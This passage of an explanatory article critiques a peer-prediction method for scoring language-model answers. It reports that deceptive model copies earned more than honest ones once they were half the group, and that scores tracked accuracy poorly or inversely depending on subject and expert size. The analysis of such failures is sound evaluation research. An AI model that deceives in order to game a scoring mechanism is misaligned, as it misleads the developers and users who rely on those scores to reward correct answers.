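The main objection is that shared errors are predictable too. If most models answer that a small shop allows 30 days for refunds, "30 days" helps predict the other models' answers, while the correct answer, "14 days", does not. The researchers reply that a well-informed model can often predict other models' mistakes. This is more plausible for the long, reasoned answers they used than for a bare number. Even where it holds, the method rewards honest answers, which can still be wrong.

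Some of the paper's own results support the objection. With four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies earned more than the honest ones once they made up half the group. A much smaller expert gave better results, although they were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so less accurate models tended to score higher.

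The choice of expert matters just as much. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between the scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, roughly zero with 3 billion, and −0.16 with 7 billion. An ordinary LLM judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. A developer who used the 7-billion-parameter expert would therefore reward wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers.
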